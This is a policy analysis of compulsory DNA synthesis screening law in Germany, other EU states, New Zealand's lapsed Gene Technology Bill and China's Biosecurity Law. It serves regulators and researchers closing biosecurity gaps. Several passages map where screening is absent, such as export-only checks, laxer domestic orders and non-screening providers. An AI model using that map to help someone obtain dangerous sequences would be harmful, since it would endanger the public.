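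Germany's War Weapons Control Act can apply to synthetic DNA inside the country. It bans developing, making, trading, acquiring or handing over biological weapons, and violators face imprisonment. The list attached to the act includes genetic elements that code for a listed toxin or confer disease-causing properties similar to those of listed pathogens. The list exempts material for civilian purposes, for scientific, medical or industrial research, and for prevention, protection or detection.

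| German law | Who has duties | Does it cover a gene made to order? |
|---|---|---|
| Infection Protection Act | People who work with human pathogens or hand them over | Probably not |
| Biological Agents Ordinance | Employers whose staff handle biological agents | No |
| Genetic Engineering Act | Laboratories that modify organisms | Only once someone uses it in an organism |
| Foreign Trade and Payments Act | Exporters | Yes, if the export lists include it |
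| War Weapons Control Act | Everyone | Yes, if the weapons list includes it and no exemption applies |

Suppose a company in Berlin receives an order for a listed toxin gene from a hospital laboratory in Hamburg. The gene stays in Germany, so the company needs no export licence. The gene is not a pathogen, so the Infection Protection Act probably does not apply. The weapons list may include it, but medical research is exempt. The company can lawfully ship the gene without asking what the hospital wants it for.

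A customer who lied to a synthesis provider to obtain a weapon would break Germany's War Weapons Control Act. The provider's liability would probably depend on what it knew or should have known. Whether a transfer is legal under the act depends on its purpose, but the act doesn't give the provider a procedure for finding out that purpose, as a screening law would.

That also weakens the position Germany took at the Biological Weapons Convention's 2011 review conference, where it argued that voluntary screening and its genetic engineering law were enough. The Genetic Engineering Act provides penalties for releasing modified organisms without a permit and lets officials refuse unreliable applicants. But officials can only assess people who apply, and a person planning a weapon has little reason to apply. The synthesis provider is better placed to notice such a person, but the act does not require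 it to check.

### The German debate

Germany appears to have no bill that would make screening compulsory. The Bundestag report of June 2026 describes the pending American and EU drafts and recommends supporting the Biotech Act, to make screening compulsory, uniform across the EU and fair to responsible providers. Its options for Germany do not include a national screening law.

The report also sets out funding measures Germany could take. Germany could press for a rule that EU-funded projects, including those outside the EU, buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop machines only from suppliers that meet specified screening standards. It could also require all German research funders to impose the same condition. Similar terms could apply to work outsourced to contract research organisations and to the use of cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers on automated equipment.

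These options come from an advisory office, and neither the Bundestag nor the government has to follow them. They are still significant because the parliament's own advisers have moved well beyond the German position of 2011. The advisers also read the EU proposal as implying a duty to screen sequences.

The draft Annex I would reportedly cover sequences of at least 50 nucleotides that match dangerous sequences from agents on recognised control lists. It would also cover sequences whose predicted function would make an organism more pathogenic or a molecule more toxic, even if they did not come from a listed organism. A German provider that now checks only for export control would therefore have to broaden its screening.

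In 2014 the German Ethics Council, in an opinion the government had commissioned, recommended legally defining the most worrying dual-use research and creating a central commission that scientists would have to consult before starting it. Legislators did not act on either recommendation.

Self-regulation filled the gap. The Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, and the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funder of university research, jointly recommend that scientists analyse the risks of security-relevant research, reduce them, and, as a last resort, not do the research. According to the Deutscher Bundestag report, at least 122 ethics committees were advising more than 300 research institutions on such research by September 2024. The DFG asks applicants to check their projects against the recommendations and, if they see an immediate risk of misuse, to add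 a statement on risks and benefits.

This system examines research projects, and a project can pass without anyone asking where the laboratory buys its DNA. It also covers only people who belong to a research institution or apply for a grant. But the DFG could add a purchasing condition to the funding terms that applicants already have to read.

The industry association BIO Deutschland welcomed the Biotech Act in March 2026, praising the Commission's effort to restore competitiveness and remove barriers for business (BIO Deutschland, 2026). It supported the act as industrial policy, which does not amount to endorsing the screening duties.

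The Bundesrat, which represents the governments of Germany's 16 federal states (Länder), adopted an opinion on the proposal on 12 June 2026. According to the Bundesrat, its health and economic committees had recommended an opinion, while its committees on EU affairs and the environment had wanted to take note of the proposal without commenting.

In the Bundesrat's *Europäische Biotech-Verordnung* (2026), the Länder reject a power for the Commission to set rules on joint inspections of clinical trials and on handing these inspections to another member state. They argue that inspection belongs to the member states, so only the member states can decide to delegate it. This could matter for screening because the Länder might well object in the same way if Parliament and the Council gave the Commission more control over biosecurity inspections, for example by setting a minimum number of audits.

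Leaving inspection to the Länder could make enforcement uneven within Germany, a problem usually discussed as one between member states. The German Chemical Society (GDCh, 2025) complains that authorities apply the Genetic Engineering Act's extensive documentation duties to laboratories differently from one Land to another, and even between districts. A provider with sites in two Länder could find the same inconsistency in screening audits.

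As for the federal government, there is no Council vote from which to infer its position on the screening articles.

### Denmark, France and the Netherlands

Denmark has gone further than Germany by controlling the material itself. Under a 2008 act, anyone needs a permit to possess, make, use or store listed biological substances, delivery systems or related materials. The act applies to public and private bodies, civilian and military. It treats research that could directly serve weapons development as a related material, so that research needs approval too. A 2017 act requires permits for companies that cultivate, produce, use or store listed pathogens that someone could use to attack animals.

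Danish law therefore binds both the maker and the holder, and, as Alexanian and colleagues noted, it extends to genetic material. For listed genetic elements, this has some advantages over a duty that falls only on providers. A Danish laboratory that orders from abroad needs a permit to possess what arrives, even if the foreign provider checked nothing. A laboratory that makes the same material on a benchtop synthesiser needs a permit to make it. The EU proposal has no comparable procedure for material that a laboratory makes for its own use.

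A permit also makes customer screening easier, since a supplier can ask to see it. The European Economic and Social Committee's plan to license end users across the EU would work in a similar way.

Unlike a screening law, a permit system depends on the holder recognising that a sequence is covered. A company that keeps a dangerous virus in a freezer can do this easily, but a small laboratory with a few hundred nucleotides of unfamiliar sequence may not know it needs a permit unless the provider tells it. Permits and screening would work better together, with the provider identifying the sequence and the state deciding who may hold it.

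France has long had a licensing regime for listed micro-organisms and toxins that, like Hungary's rules, also covers genetic material. Under such a regime, an official's decision on an application is the decisive step, and the provider's checks matter mainly because they show whether an application is needed. A French laboratory and a German one could therefore face different paperwork when ordering the same gene from the same company.

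National rules on permits for a short list of dangerous items differ, and this is the divergence the Commission has in mind, or at least the nearest thing to it. A company that sells across Europe has to know about these differences. But no company has to follow conflicting screening procedures for Danish and German customers, because neither country prescribes a procedure. The Commission would have described the problem better by saying that member states lack screening rules and differ in their rules on possession.

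Export controls can extend even to scientific publishing. In the Netherlands, scientists had to apply for an export licence to send a manuscript to an American publisher because it contained data on mutations that might help bird flu viruses spread between people through the air. The Deutscher Bundestag report uses the case to show the limits of the exemption for basic research. The same controls would not have required any check on the sale of a listed gene from one Dutch company to another.

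### Acting alone or waiting for the EU

The obvious reason for a member state to act alone is that a determined government could pass a short screening act before the EU duties apply, which might not be until 2028 or later.

EU law makes it harder for a member state to adopt its own screening rules while an EU proposal is pending. Under Directive (EU) 2015/1535, a member state must notify the Commission of draft technical rules on products before adopting them. If the Commission finds that the draft covers the same matter as a proposal before Parliament and the Council, the state must wait 12 months. A ban on supplying certain DNA without prior checks would probably count as a technical rule. If Germany notified a draft in January 2027, it might be unable to adopt it until January 2028, when the EU duties could be close to starting. The directive has an exception for urgent threats to public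 health or safety, but only if they arise from serious and unforeseeable circumstances. Governments have known about the risk from synthetic DNA for two decades, so the exception may not apply.

A better argument for one member state going first is that it would gain experience with compulsory screening. Nobody knows how often such a system would flag harmless orders, how long customers would wait, or how many inspectors a country would need. One country could find out and publish the results before the rest of the EU had to comply. It would also have to solve problems that the Deutscher Bundestag report lists as open everywhere: no generally accepted and enforceable screening standard, no mechanism for confirming that a provider's system works, and no channel for providers to share information about suspicious customers.

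It is difficult for one country to stop customers who have been refused from ordering elsewhere. A German register of refused orders would contain only refusals by German providers, and a customer turned down in Germany can order from another member state the same day. The register would miss that second order, which is the more important one to catch.

Competition is the main objection to a national statute. A German screening law would bind companies in Germany, but applying it to a provider in another member state would restrict trade within the single market, and Germany would have to justify that on security grounds. If the law covered only German companies, some customers would move to less demanding competitors abroad, as RAND warns. IBBIS's world map of synthesis companies has more than 600 whose screening practices are unclear and over a dozen that do not screen. The law could therefore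 shrink Germany's industry and leave the risk much the same.

A funding condition avoids most of this. It applies to the buyer, so a German university would have to use a provider that screens, whether that provider is in Germany, Spain or the United States. Providers that screened would gain customers. A funder can also change its terms faster than a parliament can pass a law.

RAND compared three EU-wide approaches over ten years, in a study that Sentinel Bio helped to pay for:

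| Approach | Estimated average net benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance or code of conduct | €193 million |
| Condition of EU research funding and procurement | €1.1 billion |
| Mandatory EU-wide rules | €4.6 billion |

The ranking is more believable than the exact figures. In RAND's model, a condition of funding achieves nearly six times as much as guidance but less than a quarter as much as a mandate, because companies and privately funded laboratories remain free to buy where they like. A condition that applied only in Germany would achieve even less. RAND also finds that the benefits rise more than proportionately as coverage becomes nearly universal, since each additional provider that screens leaves fewer options for a buyer trying to avoid screening. This limits what national statutes can achieve, because they cover only part of the market.

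Germany would probably do best to impose a funding condition now and put its legislative effort into the EU text. The condition could name an existing standard, such as ISO 20688-2 or the consortium's protocol, until the EU sets its own. A national statute would make more sense if the regulation stalled or the Council removed the screening articles. Germany could then prepare a bill with other member states that have large synthesis industries, so that their providers would at least face the same duties.

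### National rules that would survive an EU regulation

An EU regulation takes precedence over conflicting national law but does not remove national rules on other subjects. Most of the laws described above would therefore remain in force alongside the Biotech Act, including Germany's ban on biological weapons, its workplace rules and its permits for work with pathogens. Export licensing would also continue, because it is based on a different EU regulation.

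Danish and French permits would probably survive as well. The Commission's text would require sellers to ask customers for permits, which implies that national authorities will go on issuing them. A German laboratory's permit under the Infection Protection Act, or its registration under the Genetic Engineering Act, would become useful evidence of legitimate need. But sellers would have to learn which documents each country issues. A German customer who orders a harmless fragment of a listed virus may have no pathogen permit because the law does not require one, and a seller used to Danish customers might wrongly find this suspicious.

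National duties on sellers would be most at risk of being overridden by the regulation. If a member state required sellers to keep records for ten years while the regulation required three, a seller could argue that the EU had already settled the matter. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on whether the final text sets minimum requirements or a complete set of rules. Parliament and the Council could avoid years of litigation by stating expressly whether member states may go further.

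Without such a clause, stricter national rules fall under Article 114 of the EU treaty, the regulation's legal basis, which sets different tests for existing and new rules. A member state may ask the Commission for permission to keep a stricter rule on grounds that include public security and human health. To introduce one after the EU has legislated, it must show new scientific evidence about protecting the environment or the working environment, and the problem must be specific to that country. A government that wanted tougher screening because of a terrorist threat would struggle to meet that test.

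This gives a member state some reason to legislate early, since a rule already in place is easier to defend. It seems a poor reason to rush a statute, because the Commission can still refuse permission if the rule obstructs the single market. But it does make the present negotiations more important, because a government that lets the regulation pass without an express duty to screen sequences may find it difficult to add one to national law later.

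If the EU adopted screening rules, Germany would still need its own law to name the responsible authorities and set penalties. The Foreign Trade and Payments Act already sets penalties for breaches of the EU's export regulation, and the Precursors Act (Ausgangsstoffgesetz) serves a similar purpose for the EU rules on explosives precursors. RAND suggests those precursor rules and the EU's anti-money laundering directive as models for enforcing screening. The first German bill on synthesis screening may therefore be one that enforces an EU requirement.

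## New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill

New Zealand's government put synthesis screening before its legislature a year before the European Commission did. The science minister, Judith Collins, introduced the Gene Technology Bill on 10 December 2024. It would take genetically modified organisms (GMOs) out of the Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996 and place them under a Gene Technology Regulator, an official within the Environmental Protection Authority. A few of its more than 250 clauses cover synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesisers.

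Those clauses would let the government make screening compulsory later, but passing the bill would not in itself require any provider to screen. There is no sign that the bill passed, and it appears to have lapsed when Parliament dissolved on 1 October 2026.

### What the government could require

New Zealand Parliament's *Gene Technology Bill* has two versions. Bill 110-1 (2024) is the text as introduced, and Bill 110-2 contains the changes that the Health Committee recommended.

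In both versions, clause 157 is the enabling power for screening. It says that regulations "may" require:

- providers to screen sequences for sequences of concern, and to screen customers
- manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers to screen buyers, and to build sequence screening into the machines
- both groups to follow set steps when they supply DNA or equipment
- both groups to make reports, keep records and protect data

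The bill does not define a sequence of concern, set out how to judge a customer or name an office to receive reports of suspicious orders. The regulations would have to do all three. This could be fairly quick, because clause 169 allows regulations to incorporate standards and codes of practice from international bodies or other countries. Ministers could in principle use ISO 20688-2 or the American screening rules instead of writing their own.

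The regulations could bind anyone who makes and distributes synthetic nucleic acids "in trade or for reward", as well as resellers. A university facility that charges other laboratories for DNA would probably count as a provider. The regulations would not cover free supply, whereas the proposed EU Biotech Act would.

The bill covers synthetic nucleic acids "of any sequence length", so the regulations could set whatever minimum length ministers preferred, or none.

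The Bill's definition of benchtop equipment closely resembles the EU's, and the Bill has some of the same gaps. Clause 157 covers the companies that make and sell the machines but does not cover the laboratories that own them. It refers only to the "ability" to screen, without mentioning blocking flagged sequences.

### The penalties

A person who knowingly or recklessly supplied synthetic nucleic acids in breach of the screening regulations could face up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NZ$200,000, or both. A company could be fined up to NZ$1 million.

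A provider that was merely careless would not commit that offence, but the enforcement agency, the Ministry for Primary Industries, could ask the High Court to impose a civil penalty. The maximum for a company is at least NZ$10 million. If the company profited from the breach and the court could not readily work out by how much, the maximum would be 10% of turnover if that is more than NZ$10 million. The bill counts the turnover of all connected companies, a point the EU proposal leaves open. In that case, a group with turnover of NZ$1.2 billion could face a penalty of up to NZ$120 million.

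A provider would avoid the civil penalty if it did not know of the breach and "could not reasonably have known". A provider that never looked at the sequences it sold would struggle to use that defence.

Inspectors could demand information about synthetic nucleic acids and enter places where someone had made or distributed them. They would need a search warrant or the occupier's consent to enter a home. But they would have no screening rule to enforce until the government made regulations.

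### From passage to a duty to screen

Under the version the committee reported, several things would have to happen before a provider had to screen:

1. Parliament would have to pass the bill at its remaining stages, and the Governor-General would have to give Royal assent.
2. The clauses on approval, inspection and penalties would have to come into force. The government could choose the date by Order in Council, a formal order that the Governor-General makes on ministers' advice. If it chose none, they would start two years after Royal assent.
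3. The minister would have to decide to make screening regulations. Before recommending them, the minister would have to consult the public, the Regulator and those likely to be affected, and allow at least 30 working days for comments.
4. If the regulations required providers to have approval, the Regulator would have to publish a notice naming the approved companies and any conditions on them.
5. The regulations themselves would have to take effect.

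Only the second step has a deadline. If the bill received Royal assent on 1 July 2027, the approval clause would be in force by 1 July 2029 at the latest. But that clause begins "If the regulations require a person to be approved", so it would require nothing without regulations.

The powers to make regulations and issue approval notices would begin the day after Royal assent rather than two years later, so a willing government could have the rules ready well before the penalties started. The bill also lets the government make transitional regulations, which could suspend specified provisions for up to two years.

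A government that did not want screening regulations could decline to make them. The committee added a requirement that the minister review the Act as soon as practicable after four years, and that review might be the first formal occasion to ask why no screening regulations existed.

### What the Health Committee changed

The committee changed the synthesis clauses more than its commentary suggests.

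| | As introduced (110-1) | As reported (110-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Must providers have the Regulator's approval? | Yes, under clause 149 | Only if regulations say so, under clause 13A |
| When does the approval clause start? | The day after Royal assent | On a date the government sets, or after two years |
| What must providers and machines screen? | "Purchase requests" | "Sequences" |
| Which molecules count as synthetic? | Those that someone has built outside living cells by joining nucleic acids | Those that someone has synthesised without a template |
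| What else can regulations cover? | Suspending and cancelling approvals | Also their duration and transfer, and audits |
| Whom must the minister consult on regulations? | The public, the Regulator or affected people | All three |

The most important change is to approval. As introduced, clause 149 stated that "No person may act as a provider, manufacturer, or third party vendor" without the Regulator's approval, and it let the Regulator attach conditions. The Regulator could arguably have required screening as a condition of approval, without any regulations. Compulsory screening would then have depended on an independent official, whereas under the reported version it depends on ministers.

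The original clause would have taken effect the day after Royal assent, probably before the Regulator had set up an approval process. Every provider in the country would then have been acting unlawfully, although the penalties would not have started yet. The conditional wording avoids this, which may be why the committee chose it, but the commentary includes no explanation for the change. The committee could also have solved the problem by keeping compulsory approval and delaying its start, without leaving the decision to ministers.

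The other changes are mostly improvements. A benchtop machine does not receive purchase requests, so "sequences" is the better word. The new definition of synthetic nucleic acid excludes DNA that a laboratory copies from an existing sample, which is routine work.

The definition may leave out too much, however. Providers often grow a finished gene in bacteria to produce enough to ship. Strictly speaking, those copies have a template, the original synthetic molecule. Parliament presumably wants to cover them, and a short addition to the definition would ensure that they are covered.

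### Official reasons and submissions

The general policy statement, in which the government explains the bill's purpose, describes a system for managing GMOs in proportion to their risks, with flexible rules and closer alignment with trading partners. Flexibility and alignment could both be reasons to include a power over DNA synthesis, but the statement does not link them to one or mention screening. The explanatory note mentions the synthesis clauses only in its clause-by-clause summary.

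The committee received 14,458 submissions and heard 287 submitters in person. Its commentary reports concerns about the Regulator's independence, the meaning of "conventional processes" in breeding and the right to appeal, but it does not mention any submitter's view on screening. Some submissions may well have discussed screening; if so, the committee did not consider their points important enough to include.

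Most of the political argument was about releasing GMOs outdoors. The parties set out their positions in New Zealand Parliament's reported version of the bill:

- Labour opposed the bill in its current form. It wanted a more independent regulator, a greater role for Māori and more attention to the effect on exports.
- The Greens opposed it outright. They argued that modified crops would inevitably spread to neighbouring farms, and cited an estimate that environmental release could cut primary-sector exports by up to NZ$10–20 billion a year.
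- ACT, a coalition party, supported the bill but objected to its Māori Advisory Committee.
- New Zealand First, also in the coalition, called the bill "far too liberal" and said it would keep discussing its concerns with its partners.

None of them mentioned DNA synthesis. The committee recommended the bill only by majority, but it recommended all its amendments unanimously, including those to the synthesis clauses. This suggests that no party strongly objected to a screening power, or perhaps that few members had thought about it.

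The screening power therefore depended on a bill that was controversial for unrelated reasons. Labour complained that the government had combined widely supported uses, such as medical research, with riskier outdoor ones. The Greens suggested splitting the bill in two so that the rules for medical and contained uses could pass sooner. The synthesis clauses would fit in that less controversial half. They could also form a short separate bill, since they rely on the wider scheme mainly for a regulator and inspectors.

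### The end of the parliamentary term

The Health Committee reported no earlier than 1 October 2025, since its report cites a parliamentary question published that day. The bill then needed a second reading, a detailed debate in the whole House and a third reading.

The Gene Technology Bill does not seem to have been progressing by the final weeks of the term. In New Zealand Parliament's *Thursday, 3 September 2026* (2026), the official record of that day's sitting, the Leader of the House named three bills for the next sitting week, but not this one. The House last sat on 23 September. News Wire's *Parliament rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished* (2026) lists several bills that passed in the final week, not including the Gene Technology Bill, and reports that more than 60 others were unfinished.

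Unfinished bills lapse when Parliament dissolves (News Wire, *Nine sitting days left and about 100 bills still waiting in Parliament*, August 2026). A new House can vote to reinstate a bill at the stage it had reached, but only if someone in government wants it back.

New Zealand does not yet have a new government to make that choice. The official count of the 7 November election gave the governing coalition 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to News Wire's *Final New Zealand election count leaves the coalition one seat short* (2026). Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, could stay in power only with the support of the centrist Opportunity Party. Formal talks were only beginning on 27 November, and Opportunity's leader did not rule out another election, according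 to Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026).

The bill is unlikely to return in its present form. National and ACT, its main supporters, have 53 seats between them. Opportunity's seven would bring them to 60, six short of a majority. They would need New Zealand First, which has 12 seats and considers the bill too liberal, or one of the parties that opposed it. A revised bill with tighter rules on outdoor release might win over New Zealand First or Labour, and none of the parties' stated objections would require changes to the synthesis clauses.

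The coalition parties did little during the campaign to clarify what they would do. According to *2026 Election Q&A* (Almeida, 2026), when the Science Media Centre asked parties about gene technology and other science policies, National did not reply by the deadline and ACT declined to take part. New Zealand First said it had yet to finalise its policies in many areas.

### Whether New Zealand or the EU was first

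If an enabling power counts as a proposal for mandatory screening, New Zealand proposed it just over a year before the EU. An even earlier American bill, the 2023 Securing Gene Synthesis Act, would have directed the US health department to write screening regulations.

New Zealand's bill would not require any checks until ministers made regulations, whereas Article 44 of the European Commission's proposal would directly require sellers of listed products to check their customers. The EU proposal therefore has the stronger claim to count as a binding screening proposal if the duty must be in the text itself.

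The original clause 149 imposed a duty to obtain approval, which supporters of New Zealand's claim could cite, but that duty would have led to screening only if the Regulator made screening a condition. The committee then made the need for approval depend on regulations, which weakens the claim further.

The EU is also less far ahead of New Zealand than it appears, because the Commission's proposal only implies a duty to screen sequences. New Zealand's bill explicitly mentions both sequence and customer screening, but only as requirements that regulations may impose.

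### Imports and a small market

New Zealand has few providers of its own, so much of the benefit would depend on whether the rules covered imported DNA. They would cover some of it, since a New Zealand distributor that imports and resells synthetic DNA counts as a "third-party vendor", which the regulations could require to screen like any other provider. The same applies to a local dealer in benchtop synthesisers.

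The bill does not say whether a foreign company that ships directly to New Zealand customers, such as a laboratory in Dunedin, is acting as a provider there. Courts usually read a New Zealand statute as applying only within the country unless it indicates otherwise, so the company would probably fall outside the rules. Even if a court decided that the rules applied, New Zealand inspectors could not enter a factory in another country. The EU proposal is clearer about who is covered, since it applies to anyone who makes a listed product available on the EU market.

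Clause 157 of the bill covers those who make and sell synthetic DNA, not the laboratories that buy it. The bill does control the import of GMOs, but an ordinary DNA fragment is not an organism under its definition because it is not viable and cannot reproduce. A laboratory in Dunedin could therefore lawfully buy DNA from a foreign company that does no screening, while a competing supplier in Auckland would have to check every order.

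A small addition to the bill, requiring laboratories to buy only from approved providers, could fix much of this. Clause 149 already requires the Regulator to publish the names of approved providers, and nothing in it limits approval to New Zealand companies. Foreign companies that wanted New Zealand customers would then have a reason to apply. Public research funders could impose the same requirement on their grant recipients while the government decides what to do with the bill.

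New Zealand has too few customers to change how large foreign companies work, so a separate New Zealand standard might lead some of them to stop supplying the country. The power to adopt foreign standards is valuable because it reduces this risk. A company that already met the American standard or a future EU one could show the Regulator the same evidence, and New Zealand laboratories would lose access only to suppliers that could not meet either.

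## China's biosecurity law and its gene synthesis industry

China has a biosecurity law in force that sets penalties and allows ministries to add detailed rules. Its articles on biotechnology do not mention synthesis screening, and there appears to be no official draft that would make screening mandatory. Calls for a Chinese screening system come from scholars, mainly a group at Tianjin University that has also surveyed the country's synthesis companies.

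China's decisions on synthesis screening matter well beyond its borders. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are Chinese, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

### What the Biosecurity Law requires

China's legislature adopted the Biosecurity Law in October 2020. The law took effect on 15 April 2021, and the legislature amended it on 26 April 2024, according to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. LexisNexis' *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024) shows that the same decision amended laws on agricultural technology and the protection of minors, so the amendment was probably administrative tidying rather than new biotechnology policy. Linda Lew of the South China Morning Post reported that violators could face prison and penalties of 10 million yuan, then about US$1.5 million.

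Article 35 of the *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020, in China Daily's official English version) makes every entity that researches, develops or applies biotechnology responsible for the security of its own activities. The entity must take measures against biosecurity risks and set up procedures for training, follow-up inspection and regular reporting. A company that makes DNA to order almost certainly applies biotechnology, so these duties already bind it.

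Articles 36 to 38 divide research and development into high, medium and low risk. The government departments for science, health and agriculture must issue the standards and directories that define each class. Only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work. They must get official approval or file a record with the authorities, and must also assess the risks and prepare an emergency plan. Unlike Article 35, these three articles do not mention "application", so a provider that only manufactures what its customers have designed could argue that they do not cover it.

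Article 39 covers "important equipment" and "special biological factors", meaning biological agents that matter for biosecurity. Buyers and importers must register any item on the government's control lists, so that officials can trace it, and report it to the relevant departments. Individuals may not buy or hold listed items.

This article could help screening considerably, depending on what the lists contain. If they included benchtop synthesisers, the authorities would know who had bought one. The proposed EU Biotech Act would not give European authorities that information. If the lists included certain genes, customers would have to register each purchase. But it is unclear whether the government has ever issued the lists. *基因合成筛查的机制及应用* ("Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening") (Wang, Sun and Zhang, 2025) describes the traceability rule without citing any list. Wang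 is a legal scholar at Tianjin University, and Sun and Zhang work at its synthetic biology laboratory.

### Whether the law implies a duty to screen

Article 35 can be read as already requiring some form of screening, because a provider that sends a gene from a dangerous virus to a customer it knows nothing about has taken few, if any, measures against biosecurity risks.

Wang and colleagues argue more modestly that screening could be an important way for companies to meet their duties under the Biosecurity Law, but they also state that no country's law explicitly requires providers or equipment manufacturers to screen customers and orders. Their reading seems right, because Article 35 concerns the security of an entity's *own* activities, which need not include what a customer later does with the product. The article also does not specify what to check, so a provider could claim to comply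 by running a safe laboratory and training its staff.

ChinaTalk suggests that a few sections of the law could plausibly be read as calling for screening, and quotes Article 63, which requires government departments and military bodies to strengthen their monitoring of anyone who obtains, creates or transfers organisms, toxins, equipment or technologies that could be used for bioterrorism. The article would be a good legal basis for a screening rule, but providers have no duty under it until officials write that rule.

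China's older rules on pathogen laboratories do not fill the gap. They sort microorganisms into four classes by how infectious and harmful they are, and set requirements for collecting, transporting, storing and using each class. Wang and colleagues object that synthesis increasingly produces genes and organisms that are hard to place in any class.

Technical standards have not filled the gap in screening rules either. Shenzhen, where the genomics company BGI is based, has had a local standard for DNA synthesis laboratories since July 2023. In its official explanation of the standard, Shenzhen's market regulator describes requirements for room layout, temperature, chemicals, ammonia, fire safety and protective clothing, but none for checking the customer or the sequence. The regulator justifies the standard partly by noting that some small companies buy a single machine and start synthesising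 DNA with three or four people. Any national screening rule would have to cover companies of that size.

BGI's research arm also co-led the work on the international standard ISO 20688-2, as BGI (2024) announced, so Chinese companies have experience writing standards for this industry.

### Export controls and customs

Export control law comes closest to making Chinese providers examine their orders. The current regulation took effect on 1 December 2024 and replaced separate rules on nuclear, chemical, biological and missile-related goods. CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls for Dual-Use Items* (2024), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that exports include donations and scientific cooperation as well as sales. They also include any transfer out of mainland China, so a company in Shenzhen that sends a listed gene to a laboratory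 in Hong Kong is exporting it.

The dual-use export control list from China's Ministry of Commerce (*中华人民共和国两用物项出口管制清单*) has an entry for genetic material and genetically modified organisms. Another entry covers the technology for developing, producing or using such items, but information in the public domain and technology in basic research are exempt.

The list also controls equipment for processing biological materials, but this may not include synthesisers, even though the EU's list does. CISTEC's *中国輸出管理法・条例に基づく両用品の統一輸出管理品目リストの公布について* (2025), an analysis from a Japanese export control centre, found that the Chinese list largely follows the EU's numbering but has gaps. The Chinese list reorganised about 700 existing items and added essentially nothing new.

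Exporters must also meet requirements on who will use the goods and for what purpose, and third parties must report suspected violations, according to Covington's *China Promulgates New Dual-Use Export Control Regulations* (2024). The export rules therefore require a provider in Nanjing to work out whether a sequence is listed and who will use it if the order comes from Singapore, but not if the same order comes from Shanghai.

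Customs law adds another check at the border. The General Administration of Customs' *海关总署公告2022年第26号* (2022), issued partly under the Biosecurity Law, listed nucleic acids for medical or life science use among the "special articles" subject to health quarantine. The agency's *海关总署公告2023年第28号* (2023) replaced that list. The notices match types of goods to customs codes and do not require providers to compare sequences with a database.

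Liu (2026), in *China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms*, reported in October on an official draft policy to ban or restrict exports of important biopharmaceutical technologies. These include platforms for gain-of-function work, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities. The draft aims to keep foreigners from acquiring Chinese technology rather than to check who buys DNA.

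| Text | Stage | Must a provider screen? |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Law, Article 35 | In force since April 2021 | Not expressly |
| Biosecurity Law, Article 39 | In force, but depends on control lists | No, though buyers must register listed items |
| Dual-use export regulation and list | In force since December 2024 | In practice, for exports only |
| Shenzhen laboratory standard | In effect since July 2023 | No |
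| Limits on exporting biopharmaceutical technology | Official draft, October 2026 | No |
| A Chinese national screening system | Scholars' proposal, September 2025 | Yes, but the details remain open |

### What Chinese providers do now

The Tianjin group finished a survey of China's synthesis industry in March 2025. In *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*, a presentation to the Asia Centre for Health Security, Zhang (2025) put the Chinese market at 0.9 billion yuan in 2023, out of 7.16 billion worldwide. That is about 13%, much less than China's 34% share of providers. Chinese companies may be smaller than average or charge less, or the market figure may measure what customers in China spend rather than what Chinese companies earn.

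The survey found that companies use several programs and different minimum lengths, such as 50 or 200 nucleotides. Companies keep their own local databases of dangerous sequences and update them monthly or only once a year. Only some have a system for reporting suspicious orders. They also differ in how they store information and samples.

A slow review would also delay orders, because a company typically makes the DNA in about a day and screening does not happen in real time. Companies lack enough expert judgement to interpret the results, and Zhang reports that they rely too heavily on the customer's identity when deciding whether to accept an order.

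ChinaTalk regards identity checks as a Chinese advantage because the state already verifies the identity of most of the population. This would help a provider confirm that a customer exists, but not determine why a known employee of a respected university wants a toxin gene. The survey suggests that Chinese companies already give identity too much weight.

Zhang's most important finding for lawmakers is that companies apply low standards to domestic orders and high standards to international ones. Domestic shipments also have no special requirements. This is roughly what one would expect, since export controls cover only foreign orders. A Chinese customer may therefore face fewer questions than a foreign customer ordering the same gene from the same company.

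Chinese companies also face pressure from abroad, because they will need approval under the new US policy to sell to federally funded American researchers. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, hopes the policy will lead companies to screen all their customers. The Tianjin survey gives some reason to doubt that this will happen in China, because providers there already apply one standard to foreign orders and another to domestic ones. Unless the conditions of approval covered all its sales, a company could satisfy its American customers without changing how it screens domestic orders.

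Some large companies with Chinese links have made broader commitments as members of the international consortium. According to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, GenScript was one of its five founders. BGI Bio-Solutions joined in 2017. The five founders claimed 80% of world capacity, the same share still quoted for the whole consortium.

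ChinaTalk points out that the consortium depends on members' dues and goodwill and cannot compel other companies to screen, so a small company in Shenzhen with one machine can ignore it.

### The Tianjin proposal

Wang and colleagues want China to build its own screening system soon. In their design, software would connect regulators, providers, equipment manufacturers and customers on one platform and monitor orders as they arrive. Regulators could see where particular sequences were going, how customers intended to use them and whether their institutions could handle the risks.

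They set out the work in stages. China would first study risks across the whole supply chain and build a sequence database, with matching software and technical rules. It would then develop the platform and define each participant's responsibilities, followed by public education and training. Zhang's group also lists technical solutions for screening among its areas of work, alongside law, international cooperation and education.

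One reason for the proposal is that lists of known organisms cannot keep up with synthesis and AI-assisted design. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that screening databases have a similar weakness, so they propose screening as one safeguard among several.

Wang and colleagues' more distinctive reason is that a platform built on US screening guidance extends American export controls to other countries. The guidance, which shaped many screening tools, calls for providers to check customers against a US government list of restricted people and organisations. Such a platform could block a Chinese laboratory's order because of a US government decision, even if Chinese law allowed the sale.

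China requires a security assessment before companies send "important data" abroad, and it is uncertain whether DNA orders qualify. Trade and academic data are exempt if they are neither important nor personal. Wang and colleagues recommend prioritizing screening inside China, assessing transfers abroad, and creating a complaints procedure for customers.

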